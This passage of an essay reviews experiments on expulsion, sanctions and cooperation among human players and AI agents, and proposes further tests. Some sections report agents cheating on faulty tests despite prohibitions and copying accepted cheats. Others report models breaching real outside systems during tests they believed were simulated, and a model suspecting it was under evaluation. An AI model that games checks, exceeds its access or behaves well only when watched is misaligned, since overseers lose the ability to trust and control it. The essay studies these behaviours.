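The same students then played a version with votes after every period except the last. If at least half of the members voted against someone, that person spent the rest of the game in a second group, which received only 5 dollars per person per period. Each person who had voted for the expulsion paid a quarter of an experimental dollar. Contributions now began at 83 per cent and reached almost 98 per cent by period 12.

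Groups expelled fewer than three people on average, and the person expelled was nearly always the lowest contributor. Students who received a few votes but were not expelled tended to contribute more in the next period, so the votes also served as warnings. In the last period, when no vote could follow, contributions dropped sharply. Cinyabuguma and colleagues conclude that members had contributed mainly out of fear of expulsion, and that relying on this fear had kept them from learning to trust each other. *Cooperation limitations under a one-time threat of expulsion and punishment* describes a follow-up in which members could vote to remove others only once, after round 5. In one version, members also expected a vote on punishment after round 10, and expecting it led them to contribute more beforehand.

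Expelled students could earn very little outside the group. A member of a fully cooperating group gained 8 by withholding everything for one period, but expulsion could cut their income from 32 per period to about 5. The experiment therefore shows that people respond to a severe threat, but not how they would respond to a mild one.

It also shows that people will expel others at their own expense. Expelled students had typically still been contributing about 6 dollars, so each expulsion could cost every remaining member 1.2 dollars per period on top of the voting fee. If all the players had cared only about their earnings and known this about each other, nobody would have voted to expel anyone.

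### Rich players and productive players

Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019), in *Social dilemmas among unequals*, studied repeated games between players who differ in wealth and ability. In the two-player version, player 1 receives e₁ per round and player 2 receives e₂. The experimenter multiplies their contributions by r₁ and r₂, which represent their productivity, and splits the total equally. If a player withholds, the other never contributes again. With δ as the chance of another round, player 1 has reason to contribute everything only if

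(1 − r₁/2) × e₁ ≤ δ × r₂ × e₂/2

The left side is what player 1 gains by withholding for one round. This is the compliance condition again, where detection is certain and the outside option equals the player's own money. A rich player is therefore a powerful member, because it can do well without the other's contributions.

If both players have a productivity of 1.6 and δ is 0.8, the richer player will cooperate only if it has no more than 3.2 times as much money as the poorer one. If one player has a productivity of 1.9 and the other 1.3, the limit is 10.4 times when the more productive player is richer and 2.2 times when the less productive player is richer.

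Hauser and colleagues tested this online with five combinations of equal and unequal players. When one player was richer, that player had three times as much money as the other. Pairs earned the most when the richer player was also the more productive one. When the less productive player was richer, cooperation quickly broke down. The formula predicts this for any δ, because the richer player then gains 1.05 by withholding for every 0.95 that its partner can withhold in the next round.

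A capable AI agent that is both rich and productive might therefore be easier to keep cooperative than its wealth alone suggests. But Hubner, Staab and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiency and resilience of cooperation in asymmetric social dilemmas*, find that cooperation is most resilient when money is divided more equally than it would be to produce the most wealth. The pair that failed resembles an economy in which people own most of the property and AIs do most of the productive work. In the model, the people would be more tempted to cheat.

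### Reputation, mediators and contracts among AI agents

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of getting AI agents to cooperate. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told every agent to maximise its own points and collected more than 50,000 decisions.

The agents played four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a traveller's dilemma (in which two sellers are tempted to undercut each other's price), and a trust game (in which one player decides whether to invest with another who may keep the returns). In single games, the newer models almost always defected, with or without reasoning. Only GPT-4o, the oldest of the six models, cooperated about half the time in most games.

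Tewolde and colleagues then added four mechanisms. Under repetition, the same agents had a 0.8 probability of meeting again after each round. Under reputation, agents met random new partners and could see what each had done in its last three rounds. A mediator was a program that agents could let decide for them, and it could cooperate on their behalf if the others had also handed over their decisions. A contract set automatic payments between agents based on what each did. The agents themselves proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts.

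In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn the most.

| Mechanism | Average score | Score after users switch models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, showing the partner's record | 0.32 | Not tested |
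| Reputation, also showing the records of past partners | 0.23 | Not tested |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Cooperation fell sharply when partners changed, even though the agents could see each other's records. The difference between the two reputation scores is well within the margin of error, so it is unclear whether the extra information did harm.

Under reputation, cooperating would have earned agents more than cheating. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation earned each player 2 and mutual defection 1, while cheating a cooperator earned 3. If all its later partners would punish it, an agent gained 1 by cheating but stood to lose 1 in every later round, a total loss worth 4 at the start of the game. But the agents cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. They also cooperated more when the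 game was likely to end sooner, the opposite of what the compliance condition predicts.

This is weak evidence about exclusion because agents could not refuse a partner or vote to remove one. They could punish a defector only by defecting, which went on their own records. The game also kept giving the defector new partners. Under conditional membership, a gatekeeper can cut off an offender without any member having to damage its own record.

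Contracts and mediators did well partly because software carried them out and no agent could go back on them. In this they resemble the enforceable contracts that Salib and Goldstein propose. However, results with contracts varied widely between models, despite the high average. Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, because contracts can transfer money between agents. Claude averaged 0.56, with a wide margin of error, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes "overly nice".

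The last column of the table suggests that sanctions could improve conduct even when models don't respond to them, if operators abandon models that lose money. This supports the case for penalising operators, as long as misconduct costs them money.

### Agents that could choose to live under sanctions

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let agents choose in each round between a group with sanctions and a group without them. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game with 20 tokens of game money per round. In the group with sanctions, members could spend a token to give another member one token or take three away. The human results in the table come from an earlier experiment by Gürerk and colleagues.

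| Players | Average contribution out of 20 | Choices of the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% in the final periods | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

People punished more often than they rewarded. The models that contributed most also chose the group with sanctions, but they hardly ever punished anyone, so fear of punishment is unlikely to explain their cooperation. The medium version of o3-mini always joined the group with sanctions and punished fairly often, but contributed only about half of its tokens.

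Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are worse at cooperating, but their results are less clear, because o3-mini's average contribution rose from 9.3 to 12.6 as they increased its reasoning from low to high. In *CoopEval*, newer models defected in single games whether or not they reasoned. Instructions may matter more than reasoning. GPT-4o contributed more than two thirds of its tokens in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment, where the prompts gave it no goal. When Tewolde and colleagues told it to maximise its own points in a one-round public goods game, it kept its money about 80 per cent of the time.

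### Punishment that did not raise contributions

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had agents play a standard punishment game in groups of four. They played ten rounds with 20 tokens each, and every token in the pot paid 0.4 to each player. In one version, players could then spend a token to take three tokens from another player. In earlier experiments with people, this option raised final contributions from about 3 tokens to 15.

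Teo tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Punishment lowered final contributions at every size, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. The 7-billion-parameter model, for example, contributed 15.6 tokens without punishment and 13.6 with it.

Part of the explanation may be that the models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters gave more punishment to players who contributed more. The 32-billion-parameter model tended to punish low contributors, as people usually do, but its contributions still didn't rise. Teo warns that these patterns changed with the wording of the prompt. His software also recorded unreadable answers as no punishment, so the agents may have punished more than the results show.

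These findings may not apply to leading systems. The largest model contributed its usual amount in the final round even when the prompt identified it as final, whereas Teo cites a benchmark in which stronger models defected at the end, as people do to some extent. An agent that ignores the fact that a round is the last probably pays little attention to what it could lose in future rounds. Stronger models that plan ahead might respond better to sanctions, but they would also notice when the threat was about to end.

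Agreeing on a rule may help AI agents cooperate where punishment alone does not. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, simulated groups of AI agents that fished from a shared stock. Groups that voted on a common rule lasted 27 rounds on average, compared with about 18 for groups that could only learn from each other's success and 16 for groups that could do neither. Agents in all these groups could punish each other. The researchers removed punishment only in simulations with simple rule-based agents, where cooperation then collapsed, but that result is not evidence about language models.

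### Cheating spread even after rejection

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that when a network catches a violation, other members may learn to cheat from the offender's example rather than be deterred by it. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, about four fifths of them copies of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions prohibited cheating on the tests and required agents to report a task they could not complete. Agents working alone still cheated 7 per cent of the time.

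Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier work. When agents saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent of them cheated. Adding a line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate reduced copying only from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw these cheats still cheated.

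These agents had no membership or future income to lose, so the experiment does not test whether facing a penalty themselves would have stopped them. It shows that news of a penalty is a poor deterrent when it comes with a working example of the offence. A network that publicises its exclusions could announce who broke which rule and what the penalty was without revealing how they did it.

Warnings worked better when they came early, before the system had accepted a cheat. In one experiment, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning if the system had already accepted an earlier cheat, compared with 20 per cent if the earlier cheat had no label. In a separate experiment, where the record contained one cheat without a label, 61 of 80 agents cheated if nobody objected, 12 did after one warning in the team chat, and 2 did after two warnings.

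Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. With one planted cheater and no warnings, the share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11 per cent at the first measurement to 30 per cent three rounds later. Warnings from honest agents kept the share at 12 per cent. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

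The effect also seemed to depend on what an agent remembered, and handing the work to a fresh agent removed most of it. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents that stayed in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70 per cent of the time. Fresh agents with only their predecessor's notes did so 39 per cent of the time, close to the 32 per cent rate among agents that had first seen an empty record.

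Unlike the models that copied accepted cheats, Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see such a cheat. Vaid notes that other researchers found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so a network cannot judge an agent by its developer alone.

### Does the threat register?

A threat can change an agent's conduct only if the agent responds to how likely and how large the loss is. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham et al., 2026) tested this with five models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Six players began with 40 units each and had ten rounds to put together 120 units in a shared pool. If they fell short, they lost all their remaining savings with a probability that varied between games.

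A player who contributed a fair share kept 20. If nobody contributed, each could expect to keep 36 when the chance of disaster was 10 per cent, but 4 when it was 90 per cent. Four of the five models contributed about the fair share at every positive level of risk, and four contributed even when there was no risk. Several could identify which choice paid more at each level but kept contributing the same amount.

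Huynh and colleagues then told the models that only their own payoff mattered. Most contributed less when there was no risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little at low risk to contributing its fair share at high risk. A gatekeeper that doubled its inspections might therefore see no change in many of today's agents, because some would have behaved well anyway and the rest might not respond to the threat.

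An agent may also assign a probability s to being in a simulation. If neither the gain nor the penalty counts in a simulation, both shrink by the same proportion and the agent's choice stays the same. But an agent may care about finishing its task even in a simulation, while believing that nobody there can really be harmed or excluded. In the first worked example, its gain then stays at 20 while the expected penalty falls to 27 × (1 − s), so the violation is worthwhile if s is above about 26 per cent.

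Real incidents have shown a similar pattern. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines cases in which Anthropic's models entered real outside systems during tests. The models had been told that the setting was a simulation. Anthropic judged that they had discounted evidence that it was real and pursued their tasks recklessly. The assessment does not show how the models would have weighed a threat of exclusion, but they could hardly have taken one seriously while treating the systems' owners as fictional.

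An agent that suspects it is being tested can also behave better than usual, because it has a reason to pass. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release Anthropic model considered in almost every case that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The model may not have believed this, but good conduct in such tests is still weaker evidence of how a model will behave once a network has admitted it.

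### Whom agents vote to remove

Whether an AI agent is excluded may also depend on other agents' votes. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026), groups of 9 to 25 agents voted on which member to remove. The agents came from several families of small open-weight models, and none gained or lost anything by the result. When agents could see which family each member belonged to, they formed factions by family. They did the same when the researchers shuffled the family names or replaced them with colours, but not when the researchers removed the labels.

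In the cooperative tasks, labels reduced the groups' success rate from 96 to 81 per cent. In Cinyabuguma and colleagues' experiment, students knew each other only by random letters and mostly voted against those who had contributed least. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding model identities from the agents but keeping a record of those identities for accountability. A register could do the same by showing voters the evidence of a violation but disclosing the offender's model and operator only to the registrar.

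Assadi doubted that AIs would unite against people simply because they are AIs. These results partly support his view, since the agents divided among themselves, but they also show that a meaningless label can be enough to create sides. The experiment included no people, so it can't show whether "human" would become such a label.

### A test of exclusion for powerful agents

None of these experiments expelled an AI agent that could do well elsewhere. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues came closest, because their agents could leave the group with sanctions at any time, but the other members could not keep them out.

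A direct test could repeat Cinyabuguma and colleagues' game with AI agents and vary what an expelled agent earns. Suppose the game has a 0.8 probability of continuing after each period, every other agent contributes everything, and any agent that withholds its contribution is expelled. Membership is worth 32 per period, and withholding gains an agent 8 immediately.

| Income after expulsion, per period | Value of the threat | What a self-interested agent should do |
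|---|---|---|
| 5 | 108 | Contribute |
| 25 | 28 | Contribute |
| 31 | 4 | Withhold |

If agents contribute the same amount at all three levels, the threat of exclusion isn't keeping them cooperative. If their contributions fall only at the highest level, exclusion is working as the compliance condition predicts. Running the test on several generations of models would show whether more capable agents respond more strongly to their outside options.

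A second version would make one agent more valuable to the group than the others. Each dollar it contributed could pay every member 0.5 dollars instead of 0.2. If it contributed only half of its money, each of the others would still receive 2.5 dollars per period from it, which they would lose by expelling it. That is about twice the 1.2 dollars per period that the students gave up to punish free riders. Agents instructed to maximise their own points might keep the offender, and the experiment would show how much free riding they would tolerate before voting it out.

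The penalty should also matter outside the game. Researchers could give each agent a long task and let the group control part of the computing time that agent needs, so expulsion would slow its real work. They could then compare agents that express doubt about the setting with agents that do not. They could also check whether agents that obeyed during the trial keep obeying once they have all the computing time they need.
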